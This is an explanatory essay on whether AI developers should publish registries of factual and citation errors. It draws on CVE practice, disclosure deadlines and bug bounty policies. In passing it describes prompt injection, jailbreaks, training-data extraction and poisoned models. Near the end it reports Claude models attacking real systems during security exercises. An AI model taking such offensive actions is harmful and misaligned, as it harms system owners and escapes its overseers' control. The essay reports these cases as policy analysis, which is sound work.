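# Should AI developers keep public registries of factual and attribution failures?

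## What a public registry of AI errors would record

A public registry of AI errors is a searchable list of reported mistakes by AI models. Each entry has a fixed identifier, a description and a status such as "open" or "fixed". The software industry has had such a list for security holes since 1999, but AI developers offer little of the sort for cases when a chatbot tells someone something untrue. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve channels for reporting problems with AI systems and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive, or share them with competitors whose models may have the same fault. The question is whether developers should start keeping public registries, and whether methods developed for software security suit errors of fact.

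### Factual and attribution failures

A factual failure is an AI output that presents something false as true. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, a summary shown above search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses the case to show that such errors occur without intent, because Google did not want to mislead anyone and the system has no beliefs to misreport.

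An attribution failure is an output that credits a statement to a source that does not exist, does not contain it, or is the wrong one. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs a heavily used research archive, encountered so many that it published a warning, *Important notice*, in December 2025 (Library Learning Space, 2026). Chatbots had been inventing catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names a "Journal of International Relief" among the inventions.

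Factual and attribution failures can each occur without the other. The bee story existed and made the claim, so Google's summary had a real source for a false statement. A chatbot can also state a true fact and cite an article that doesn't exist.

Factual and attribution failures are both usually called "hallucinations", and researchers understand their causes fairly well. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace them to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It learns spelling and grammar because their patterns recur constantly, but it has no pattern from which to learn a stranger's birthday, which may appear once or never. They prove that after this stage, a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge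 whether a given statement is valid. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Later training reduces such errors, but most of the tests developers use to choose between models reward guessing. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each confidently gave a different wrong answer.

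The same model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs, a property called nondeterminism. In an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got a different wrong date each time. Someone who looks up an error in a registry and then tries the question may well see a different answer, possibly a correct one.

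Researchers disagree about how far error rates can fall. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and concludes that the practical goal is to manage and disclose errors. Kalai and colleagues put more weight on incentives. They argue that a model can decline to answer, and that better scoring would teach it to do so. On either view, some errors will remain for years, so a registry would have to describe faults that become less common but don't disappear.

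### Practices borrowed from software security

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading private data, altering it, or taking a service offline. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, a voluntary international body, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, the CVE identifier, so that a researcher, a vendor and a hospital's IT department can be sure they are talking about the same fault.

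The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. A numbering authority is an organisation allowed to assign CVE identifiers, often the vendor itself. The vendor gets the first chance to assign one. If the vulnerability is already public and the vendor refuses, or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the program decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs someone else to assign the identifier. Each problem that a vendor can fix independently of others gets one identifier, so two products that share the faulty code share an identifier. Each record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the weakness in prose, give its type or cause where the authority can determine it, and cite a public reference outside the record. Anyone may dispute a record, and a disputed record carries a tag and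 an explanation.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a problem privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or at an agreed deadline, whether or not the vendor has fixed it by then. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, describe researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT emit passages of its training data, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing. The wait keeps a working attack from criminals while the vendor repairs the product, and the deadline stops the vendor from postponing the repair indefinitely. An invented citation is much less useful to criminals, so the argument for secrecy is weaker, though a developer may still want time to check the report.

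The last borrowed practice is the advisory, a public notice that says what is wrong, who is affected and what to do. Vendors that assign their own CVE identifiers must have a place to publish such information, open to anyone without a login. The ICRC warning is in effect an advisory, though it came from an organisation affected by the errors. It describes the fault and directs people who got an archive reference from a chatbot to the official catalogue.

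### An invented example and its entry

In a hypothetical case, a tester asks a chatbot for published sources on an interaction between two drugs, using six wordings of the question and running each ten times. In 3 of the 60 runs, the chatbot cites the same nonexistent journal article. The failure rate, meaning the share of repeated runs of the same or equivalent questions in which the error appears, is 5 per cent.

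The fake article is an attribution failure, but it is hardly a vulnerability. It can occur without an attack, and the CVE Program advises numbering authorities not to count behaviour that has no security impact. The same rules forbid them to decide whether to assign a number solely by the type of technology, including artificial intelligence, so the fake article is kept off the CVE list because of the kind of harm it does.

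A chatbot's reference to a fake article may count as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues coined this use of "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits, whether or not anyone can exploit it. The purpose and limits should appear in the model card, where the developer states what a model is for, how it performs and where it fails. The fake article is a flaw if the card promises checkable references on medical questions, but if the card warns that the model makes references up, the developer can reply that this is a known limit. A developer could thus shrink its list of flaws by promising less. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly, as anything that permits a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, which leaves developers less room to do this.

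An incident is an event in which an AI system has caused harm. The fake article would lead to one if a pharmacist relied on it and a patient fell ill. A real incident appears in a monitor kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *German Court Holds Google Liable for Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) records that AI Overviews falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and damaged their reputations. A list of incidents alone would leave out the fake article until it had harmed someone.

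An entry for the invented case might look like this.

| Field | Content (all of it invented) |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AIE-1900-0001 |
| Type | Attribution failure: the cited article does not exist |
| Model version | ExampleChat 4.1, release of 10 February |
| Access route | Public website, web search switched off, user in Ireland |
| Prompt family | Requests for published sources on an interaction between drug A and drug B, in six wordings |
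| Runs and failures | 60 runs, 3 failures |
| Evidence of falsity | The journal's contents list has no such article, and its editor confirms that the journal never published one |
| Developer's response | Acknowledged the report on 14 March; gave no date for a fix |
| Dates | Private report on 2 March; publication on 31 May, after 90 days |
| Status | Open |

The "1900" follows a convention of the CVE Program, which reserves identifiers beginning "CVE-1900-" for examples and tests so that nobody mistakes them for real ones.

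Version and access route need separate lines because one product name can cover many different systems. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the access channel and, because laws differ by place, the user's location. They use these details to triage reports as valid, invalid, urgent or duplicate. Most existing forms ask for little beyond the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. Cattell and colleagues point out that users often cannot see which version they are using. Once the vendor has changed the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the old behaviour, so an entry without a version and a date would soon be impossible to check.

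The evidence entry is harder to complete than it looks, because an empty search result is only weak proof that a source is imaginary. The ICRC notes that a reference may be untraceable because the citation is incomplete or another institution holds the document. Confirmation from the journal is much stronger proof.

Each entry would include the number of runs because everyone expects AI models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues draw a comparison with a spam filter. A report that one unwanted email got through is of almost no use to the vendor, while a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. They distinguish one-off errors, which fall within the model's expected error rate, from systematic ones. Three failures in 60 runs could be either, and it takes some statistics to tell which. They also want the vendor to retest accepted reports periodically, since a fault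 that disappears in one version can return in the next, so the registry would record a date with each "fixed" status.

### What the registry could list, and who could keep it

The sample entry describes a class of error, invented sources in answers to one kind of question. A registry could instead have one entry per false claim, so each invented article would need its own entry. This would help a reader who has come across one of those citations and wants to know if it is real. Developers can also sometimes correct answers individually. EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* reports that Google withdrew AI Overviews for a few health queries after The Guardian reported misleading ones, including one that listed a Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. But withdrawing an answer doesn't fix whatever produced it, and the number of possible false claims is unlimited.

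Recording errors by class comes closer to the CVE rule of one number per fixable problem, but it is difficult to decide how broad each class should be. The fake article might belong under drug interactions, medical citations, or invented references in general, and the developer may not know which of these a single repair would cover. Under the CVE Program's rules, an authority that cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign them one identifier.

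A third option is to publish only error rates, measured on a common set of questions, instead of individual entries. This stretches the word "registry", since no single error gets an identifier, but it makes models much easier to compare. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025) argues for such tests because closed, unrepeatable ones prevent open comparison of models. The choice of rate matters a great deal. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. Yet o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. A table of accuracy alone would therefore rank o4-mini higher, which would mislead readers worried about false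 statements.

Someone would have to maintain any of these lists. A developer knows its own versions and can rerun the questions, but it would also decide which of its failures the public sees. Cattell and colleagues argue that the vendor should not be the only one to decide whether a flaw exists, especially when nobody else can verify it, and they propose an independent panel to hear appeals. An outside body could maintain the whole list, as the OECD does for incidents. It would have less access to the facts, and it would need a way for developers to respond, which Cattell and colleagues found missing in 2024 from two well-known public databases of AI harms. In the CVE arrangement, which falls between these two options, the vendor has the first say and a supervisor oversees it.

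Supporters hope that a registry would warn people before they rely on a false answer, speed up corrections and let buyers compare developers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting claims to the major chatbots in February 2026 and counted 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves within days, often citing the charity's articles, while others kept giving the wrong answer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes further uses for reports of actual harm, including testing safeguards and pricing insurance. One difficulty is that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, which makes an error hard to confirm and harder to declare fixed. People could also flood the registry with trivial or slanted complaints, and developers could fix only the answers to the listed questions. Lawyers may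 add that a developer who publishes an entry has admitted in writing that its product gave people false information.

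## What identifiers, deadlines and advisories did for software security

Identifiers, deadlines and advisories each solved a different problem in software security. Each rests on assumptions about how software breaks and how people fix it, and only some of those assumptions hold when a chatbot invents a journal article.

### From a private report to a public advisory

Suppose a researcher finds a way to read other people's messages on a popular mail server and reports it to the vendor. The vendor is also a numbering authority, so it decides first whether the problem is a vulnerability. If it accepts that it is, the CVE Program advises every other authority to agree. If it refuses, the program's supervising body can overrule it once the problem is public, but while the problem is private, the researcher has to open a dispute.

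Letting vendors number their own bugs creates a conflict of interest, which the program limits in several ways. A vendor that accepts requests only on terms that would hinder numbering or publication loses its right to decide first whether to assign a number. An authority that still can't decide after an honest effort should assign a number anyway, so that people have a way to discuss the problem. The program's board can revoke an authority's status for serious or repeated rule violations.

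These checks work best when someone outside the vendor knows about the bug. If the vendor's own staff find one, the program recommends publishing it when it could cause significant harm, or when people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. Because this is only a recommendation, vendors have considerable freedom to fix bugs without disclosing them.

Once an authority has made a number public, it has 72 hours to publish the record, though the program prefers 24. An authority can assign a number even if no fix is available. It can later add the fixed version to the record, merge the record with a duplicate, split it in two, or withdraw it with an explanation. Authorities can also number bugs in products that no longer get fixes, with a tag to warn readers.

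The record identifies a vulnerability but doesn't rank it. Security teams rank vulnerabilities by a severity score, usually from 0 to 10, which reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it would do. The numbering authority can supply a score. Until April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also aimed to add its own score and a list of affected products to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database. The vendor then tells customers in an advisory what to install or switch off. The advisory must cite the CVE identifier and may not contradict the record.

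The program expects disagreement at every stage. It asks the parties to try to settle a dispute among themselves before starting the formal procedure. Program members must show the "disputed" tag and its explanation wherever they display the record, so people can use a record long before everyone accepts it.

The program itself sets no disclosure deadline and requires no particular disclosure policy. Authorities and researchers bring their own.

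### Why researchers set deadlines

The vendor pays for a repair, while its customers suffer most of the harm from waiting. Suppose, as an invented example, that a repair costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by the number of days it takes, so finishing in 60 days costs $60,000 and finishing in 180 days costs $20,000. Each day of delay also does $1,000 of damage, and the vendor bears a ninth of that through complaints and lost business.

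The best day to finish the repair is the one when waiting another day would save as much in repair costs as it would add in damage. If everyone's losses are counted, that is day 60, and the total cost is $120,000. A vendor that counts only its own losses prefers day 180, which raises the total cost for everyone to $200,000.

Now suppose the researcher promises to publish on day 90. If publication would raise the vendor's own loss to $1,000 a day, because customers would know whom to blame, the vendor does best to finish the repair on day 90. The total falls to $130,000, and the researcher never has to carry out the threat. But if the vendor cannot finish in time, publication gives attackers information while users still have no repair.

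How much disclosing a vulnerability helps attackers, and how much it hurries vendors, are empirical questions. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) set out to measure both in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, at a time when some people supported instant publication and others supported little or none.

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, defends deadlines in its policy FAQ. Its researchers had let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Meanwhile, attackers were finding or buying many of the same bugs, so keeping them secret did not protect users.

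The team also argues that attackers gain little when it publishes an unfixed bug. Its reports usually cover only one of several parts an attack needs, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have found another bug. This is plausible for hard bugs in well-defended products, but the team acknowledges that some attackers wait for published bugs that need little further work, such as design flaws and logic errors.

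### What happened to repair times

The best-known statistical test is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They compiled vulnerability histories from CERT/CC, a US centre that relays reports to vendors, and SecurityFocus, a website that published them. They estimated that the chance of a patch arriving at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times once the vulnerability was public.

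The public vulnerabilities were not a random sample, so the result depends on adjusting for how they differed from private ones. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blogger's reanalysis of 2001–2003 data that the four researchers released, shows how much the adjustment matters. In the raw data, public vulnerabilities went unpatched for longer than private ones. The blogger suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous bugs privately and that vendors deal with those first.

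After adjusting for severity, year, vendor size and open-source status, the blogger concludes that patches took about 35 per cent longer on average for privately reported bugs than for publicly disclosed ones. The gap was largest for minor bugs, at about 90 per cent, and about 13 per cent for severe ones.

This conclusion may be backwards. The blogger used a Cox model, which here estimates the chance of a patch at each moment, so a positive coefficient means a faster patch. The coefficient for severity is positive, as one would expect if vendors hurry to repair dangerous bugs. But the averaged effect of private reporting is also positive, which would mean that private reports got faster patches, unless the public and private labels in the data are the reverse of what the blogger described. The estimated effect also changes direction between 2001 and 2003, and the model explains little of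 the variation in patch times. The reanalysis therefore cannot count as independent support for the 2010 result.

By July 2025, Project Zero's tracker listed 2,131 vulnerabilities with a 90-day deadline. The team had published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors met the deadline for 95.5 per cent. Since February 2015, vendors who are close to finishing a patch have been able to get 14 extra days. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the extra time. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, broke down average repair times for reports made between 2019 and 2021.

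| Vendor | 2019: average days (reports) | 2020: average days (reports) | 2021: average days (reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 (61) | 63 (13) | 64 (11) |
| Microsoft | 85 (46) | 87 (18) | 76 (16) |
| Google | 49 (26) | 22 (13) | 53 (17) |
| Linux | 32 (12) | 22 (8) | 15 (5) |
| Others | 63 (54) | 54 (35) | 29 (14) |
| All | 67 (199) | 54 (87) | 52 (63) |

The overall average fell by 15 days, but about half of that fall comes from 14 reports sent to the mixed group of other vendors in 2021. Schoen warns that the team may have been studying different products by then. Google, whose products Project Zero treats like any other vendor's, was slightly slower in 2021 than in 2019.

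The larger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Every report in the table carried a deadline, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons, such as more frequent software releases. The nearest thing to a comparison is the team's account of the years before deadlines, together with its report that one vendor became 40 per cent faster over seven years at responding to bugs in the same product.

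Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over reports that had no deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from fixing some bugs sooner and others later. Deadlines probably speed up repairs of the bugs they apply to, but the evidence for an improvement across all bugs is much weaker.

The team has since begun announcing bugs before publishing their details. Under a trial policy described by Willis (2025), it names the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a bug. The vendor still has 90 days to fix the bug, and if it does so in time, the details stay private for another 30 days while people install the patch.

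### Reporting clocks in EU law

The European Union has since set legal reporting deadlines for vendors. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. For severe security incidents, the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply, but the final report is due within a month.

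These duties took effect on 11 September 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the reporting website the same day (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The first version is only in English, requires manufacturers to type each notification into a web form, and does not yet take voluntary reports. The Act's technical requirements for products follow in December 2027 (NCSC Ireland, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

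The EU reporting deadlines differ from Project Zero's deadline in two ways. First, they require a manufacturer to notify but do not alone force a repair, because the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due only once a remedy exists. Second, they give early notice to national response teams and ENISA, not the public, so customers still depend on the vendor's advisory. The deadlines have applied for less than three months, so it is too early to tell whether they have changed how vendors behave.

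### The surge of 2026

The CVE list gained more than 100,000 entries between January and mid-November 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. The National Vulnerability Database had been behind since early 2024. NIST (2026) reports that submissions grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear the backlog.

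On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE entry. It still lists them all, but it now adds details only to priority ones, including vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It aims to process those within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It moved the unanalysed entries from before March to a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds a severity score where the numbering authority has given one. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some dangerous vulnerabilities, and users can request an analysis by email.

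In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on the surge, and more than 700 people registered. Participants said their workloads had risen sharply, partly because of duplicate and false machine-written reports, and that they would struggle to keep up. Deana O'Meara of the chipmaker NVIDIA said bugs had become easy to find, so the hard part was now confirming and fixing them. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said engineers can spend longer deciding whether a bug is exploitable than they would need to fix it.

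Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security objected to talk of an apocalypse. Gamblin argued that CVE is a system for naming things, and that a longer list partly means more organisations are reporting what they find. Only a small share of entries calls for urgent action. The forum ended without clear agreement on wider changes to the program.

One response is a six-month trial for leading AI companies whose models find bugs in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let these companies assign identifiers themselves, on conditions meant to keep the extra work from falling on others. A person has to validate each finding, and the company has to supply reproducible evidence and, where feasible, a proposed repair. The company may not assign an identifier to a bug in a product whose vendor is already a numbering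 authority. Other vendors get 72 hours to have an authority of their choice assign the identifier.

The surge has strained both the naming and the analysis of vulnerabilities, but it is analysis that NIST has cut back. New vulnerabilities still get identifiers and appear in the database, but many no longer get an independent severity score. A registry of AI errors would face the same pressure, probably sooner, because anyone with a chatbot and a reference book can find a false statement. If a central staff had to investigate and rank every report, the registry could fall behind in its first year.

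### The same practices applied to false statements

Many security advisories exist to get people to install an update. According to Schoen's figures for 75 bugs in three web browsers, developers took an average of 9 days to publish a patch and another 37 to release it to users. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can skip most of that second wait, since it can change the model for everyone at once. Its users have nothing to install, so Project Zero's 30 days for installing patches would have no purpose.

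Models that people download and run themselves are an exception. Their old versions stay in use after the developer releases a better one, as old software does, and someone has to tell those users to switch.

Even on a hosted model, a repair does not correct the wrong answers people already have. If a pharmacist has copied the fake article from the earlier example into a set of guidelines, it stays there after the chatbot stops citing it. The CVE Program recommends publication when people outside the company need to act, as they do here. Advisories are therefore well suited to AI as well as software, though their purpose changes. Before a repair, an advisory can warn people to look up every medical citation or use another source for that kind of question. After a repair, it can identify which past answers to check. It has to be specific to be useful, since a general notice that chatbots make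 mistakes does not help anyone decide which citations to recheck.

Few false statements by AI models are useful to criminals, so there is little reason to keep most of them secret for long. A registry could publish the full details within days, once the developer has had a chance to check them. One exception is when a model keeps recommending a software package that does not exist, because an attacker can register the name and fill it with malicious code. Another is when a model falsely accuses a private person of a crime, because a detailed public entry would spread the accusation.

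This also weakens the deadline. Publication puts pressure on a software vendor partly by embarrassing it and partly by making its customers less safe. Publicizing an invented citation mostly just embarrasses the developer. Neither the 2010 study nor Project Zero's figures separate the two effects, so we can't use them to estimate how fast developers would respond to embarrassment alone. The original reason for a deadline still applies, since people who rely on a false answer suffer most of the harm, often without finding out where it came from.

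A deadline for repair would also be hard to apply. A vendor can usually fix a particular vulnerability in its software, but an AI developer may only be able to make an error rarer. A more realistic deadline would be for the developer to say whether it accepts the report, what it intends to do, and what users should do in the meantime.

When a vendor declines to fix a reported flaw, Project Zero publishes the report straight away, marks it "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's reasons. The team says vendors have assessed its reports more carefully as a result. Only 14 of the 376 reports in Schoen's data ended this way, but AI developers might usually answer that they know about an error and can't fully fix it.

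Identifiers carry over most easily, since a shared name is useful whatever kind of product made the error, but the counting rules would need to change. The CVE Program recommends separate numbers for different products unless the numbering authority knows that they share the faulty code. Outsiders cannot see what AI models have in common, so if five chatbots repeated the same false claim, applying this rule literally would probably produce five entries. A single entry listing all five chatbots would be more useful to a reader checking the claim.

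Current severity scores don't suit factual errors because they measure what an attacker could do. A false claim about a drug interaction and a false football result would both score near zero. The "disputed" tag would probably be used more than it is now. Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with developers about how serious a bug is, and it can usually support its case with working code. Someone who reports a false statement about a war or a living politician can't demonstrate the error that way, and the developer may be able to cite a respectable source that supports the statement.

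## What developers' policies and reporting laws now cover

The largest AI developers already use many of the practices of software security. They accept reports from outsiders and pay for good ones, and OpenAI also publishes CVE records. They mostly exclude factual errors from these processes.

### Where a report of a false answer can go

OpenAI can assign CVE identifiers, the standard public labels for security vulnerabilities, for its own products. In its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge each report within three business days, offers to credit the finder, and promises a public page of CVE identifiers with links to advisories. These are most of the parts of a registry, but the policy covers only security vulnerabilities. It explicitly excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), which OpenAI asks people to report through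 other channels.

The fake medical article from the earlier example would also fall outside OpenAI's usual scope for identifiers, which covers vulnerabilities in software it distributes but not problems on its own servers, where ChatGPT composes its answers. Even a security vulnerability on those servers would usually get no public identifier. This is reasonable if identifiers are mainly used to tell people what to update, but less so for false citations that people have already copied.

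In March 2026, the company started a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of risks that fall short of a security vulnerability. The fake article does not clearly qualify, because the risks that OpenAI (2026) lists are mostly harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of company secrets and ways around account controls. The list includes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that someone else's AI agent will read. To qualify, the attack has to work at least 50 per cent of the time.

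That threshold gives an idea of how reliably a problem must recur before a developer will pay for it, though it doesn't apply to factual errors. The fake article appeared in 5 per cent of runs, so a registry with the same threshold would leave it out. But an error that appears once in 20 runs can reach many people if enough of them ask the question.

OpenAI will also consider other problems case by case, if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A false citation about a drug interaction might meet the first condition but would be unlikely to meet the second, because a tendency to invent references has no discrete fix.

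Google has excluded factual errors from its bug bounties since at least 2023, when it listed hallucinations as out of scope and pointed to a separate channel for problems with content. It kept the exclusion when it created a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. People who find a false answer are supposed to use the product's feedback button.

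Microsoft comes closest to accepting such reports alongside security ones. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* typically pays nothing for problems with content, but researchers can report them through the same portal as vulnerabilities by selecting "AI derived harm". A short programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026 had the same arrangement, and specifically listed factually incorrect content among the problems that typically earn no reward.

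Microsoft may not investigate a report filed this way. It classes each content problem as in or out of scope for investigation and gives none of them a severity rating. Its category for false information covers content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", but nobody intends an invented citation to deceive. Microsoft adds that its categories are not exhaustive and that it welcomes reports about societal harm, so its staff could still choose to investigate the fake article.

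The bounty policy that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, adopted in May 2026 explicitly excludes hallucinations. It gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks, safety issues and "similar concerns". Meta's policy does not mention hallucinations. Meta pays for reports of privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data, and says it often closes reports because they describe an ordinary bug with no security risk.

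xAI, the maker of Grok, doesn't mention hallucinations in its security contact file either, at least in a February 2026 copy that expired in June. The file lists a separate email address for "model safety issues" such as prompt injection and jailbreaking. Someone who wanted to report the fake article to Anthropic or xAI would have to guess whether an invented citation counts as a safety issue.

Smaller companies tend to offer less. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. The policies mentioned hallucination seven times, six of them to exclude it.

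In the same survey, 65 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI gave a timeline for responding to reports, compared with 31 per cent of the others. Asking developers to respond to reports of factual errors within a set time would therefore extend a promise that many already make about security.

### Why developers exclude factual errors

Piao and colleagues also collected companies' reasons for excluding AI problems of all kinds, not only hallucinations. Eight companies wanted more evidence of impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five said the problems could not be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they had no way to patch the problems.

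Security programmes can reasonably exclude false statements that have no security impact, but that is a poor reason to have no public record of them, because they may do other kinds of harm. The researchers compared the policies with 320 events involving companies in their sample, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Most of these events concerned unsafe or misleading content, while the companies' policies concentrated on technical attacks. The database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so it probably over-represents failures that are easy to see, such as a chatbot's offensive answer, compared with less visible ones, such as data theft. Even so, many of the AI failures that the public hears about are of a kind that bounty programmes exclude.

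Saying that errors are expected behaviour is a fair response to a report of a one-off error, but a weaker response to a report that a named version invents sources in 5 per cent of answers about drug interactions. Stating the failure rate also partly answers the reproducibility objection, because readers then know roughly how often to expect the error. If a company cannot patch an error, its users have more reason to want a warning.

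Google has explained more fully than most developers why it handles content problems through user feedback rather than a reward programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) write in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that its feedback button records details staff need to diagnose the behaviour, such as the user's context and the model version. The remedy is then long-term training that affects the whole model. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google also argues that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems because its purpose is to encourage reports of security and abuse issues and pay for them promptly.

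Google is right about the details, which other developers also asked for in the survey by Longpre and colleagues. It is probably right about rewards too. A company that paid for every false answer would keep receiving reports, many of which would not lead to a specific fix.

A registry does not have to pay anyone, and a report that starts with a feedback button can still lead to a public entry. Microsoft's programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot combined button feedback with formal reports. Researchers pressed the "thumbs down" button under the faulty answer and entered the conversation's identification number, then put the same number in a formal report. This gave Microsoft the technical details and left the researcher with a written report on file. In its announcement, Google does not promise a reply or a public record to people who press its feedback button.

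### Whether a model can have a CVE identifier

People also disagree about whether AI models should have CVE identifiers at all. NVIDIA makes the most detailed case against them in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, which compares a model to a database. When an attacker uses carefully written queries to extract secrets from a database one bit at a time, the database is working as designed, and the fault lies in the application that let the queries through. NVIDIA argues that a model that reveals training data or obeys a malicious prompt is likewise working normally, so any identifier should go to the application that failed to control access or check the output.

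Before giving a model an identifier, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users recognise and fix it. It thinks the answer to both is almost always no. It sees a possible exception for models whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned to plant hidden behaviour, because the result is a particular file that people can identify and stop using.

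The CVE Program's working group on AI took a similar position in a draft playbook for companies that release AI products. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. Its examples were prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads a model file. Participants in the discussion also called for more precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit.

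The security company Zafran argues in a blog post that problems specific to AI take longer to fix because they lack identifiers like those in the CVE list. Its examples include prompt injection and poisoned data, so its argument supports naming attacks on AI systems but has little bearing on false statements that occur without an attack. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorted CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain, and those involving attacks on AI. An ordinary factual error doesn't clearly fit any of these groups.

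The fake article fails NVIDIA's first question because it breaks no security guarantee, so it should not get a CVE identifier. But it may well pass the second by being specific to one model. If only ExampleChat 4.1 keeps citing the article, an identifier would help a pharmacist who finds the citation in a set of guidelines learn where it came from. A general entry about chatbots inventing sources would fail the second question. NVIDIA's objection to CVE identifiers for models is therefore compatible with a separate registry of factual errors, provided its entries are specific.

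A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model could check each citation against a catalogue before showing it to the user. Invented articles might then reach users of one product but not users of another built on the same model. A registry entry would therefore have to name the product as well as the model, and the company best placed to fix the problem may not be the one that trained the model.

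At the same meeting, the CVE Board discussed how to handle records that stay in dispute permanently. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision, while others saw more value in the current policy of showing both positions. Showing both would suit disputes over history or politics, but it would work less well for an invented citation, because one side is wrong and readers need to know which.

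### What developers publish about errors

Developers publish overall error rates in system cards, which are long versions of a model card that accompany a major release. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The o3 model answered 59 per cent correctly and gave false answers to 33 per cent. An older model, o1, attempted fewer questions and got 47 per cent right and 16 per cent wrong.

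These figures are useful for choosing between two OpenAI models. They are less useful for comparing companies, since each developer chooses its own tests, and no one can use them to check whether a particular answer is false.

Developers also publish accounts of individual events, mostly when a model has done something alarming. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed several cases in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises, and released a transcript so that others could build on its analysis. In one test, the company had altered the transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic's account comes close to what a good registry entry would need, which is the evidence, a test under changed conditions, and enough material for outsiders to check the conclusion. According to Fortune's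 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in the same month.

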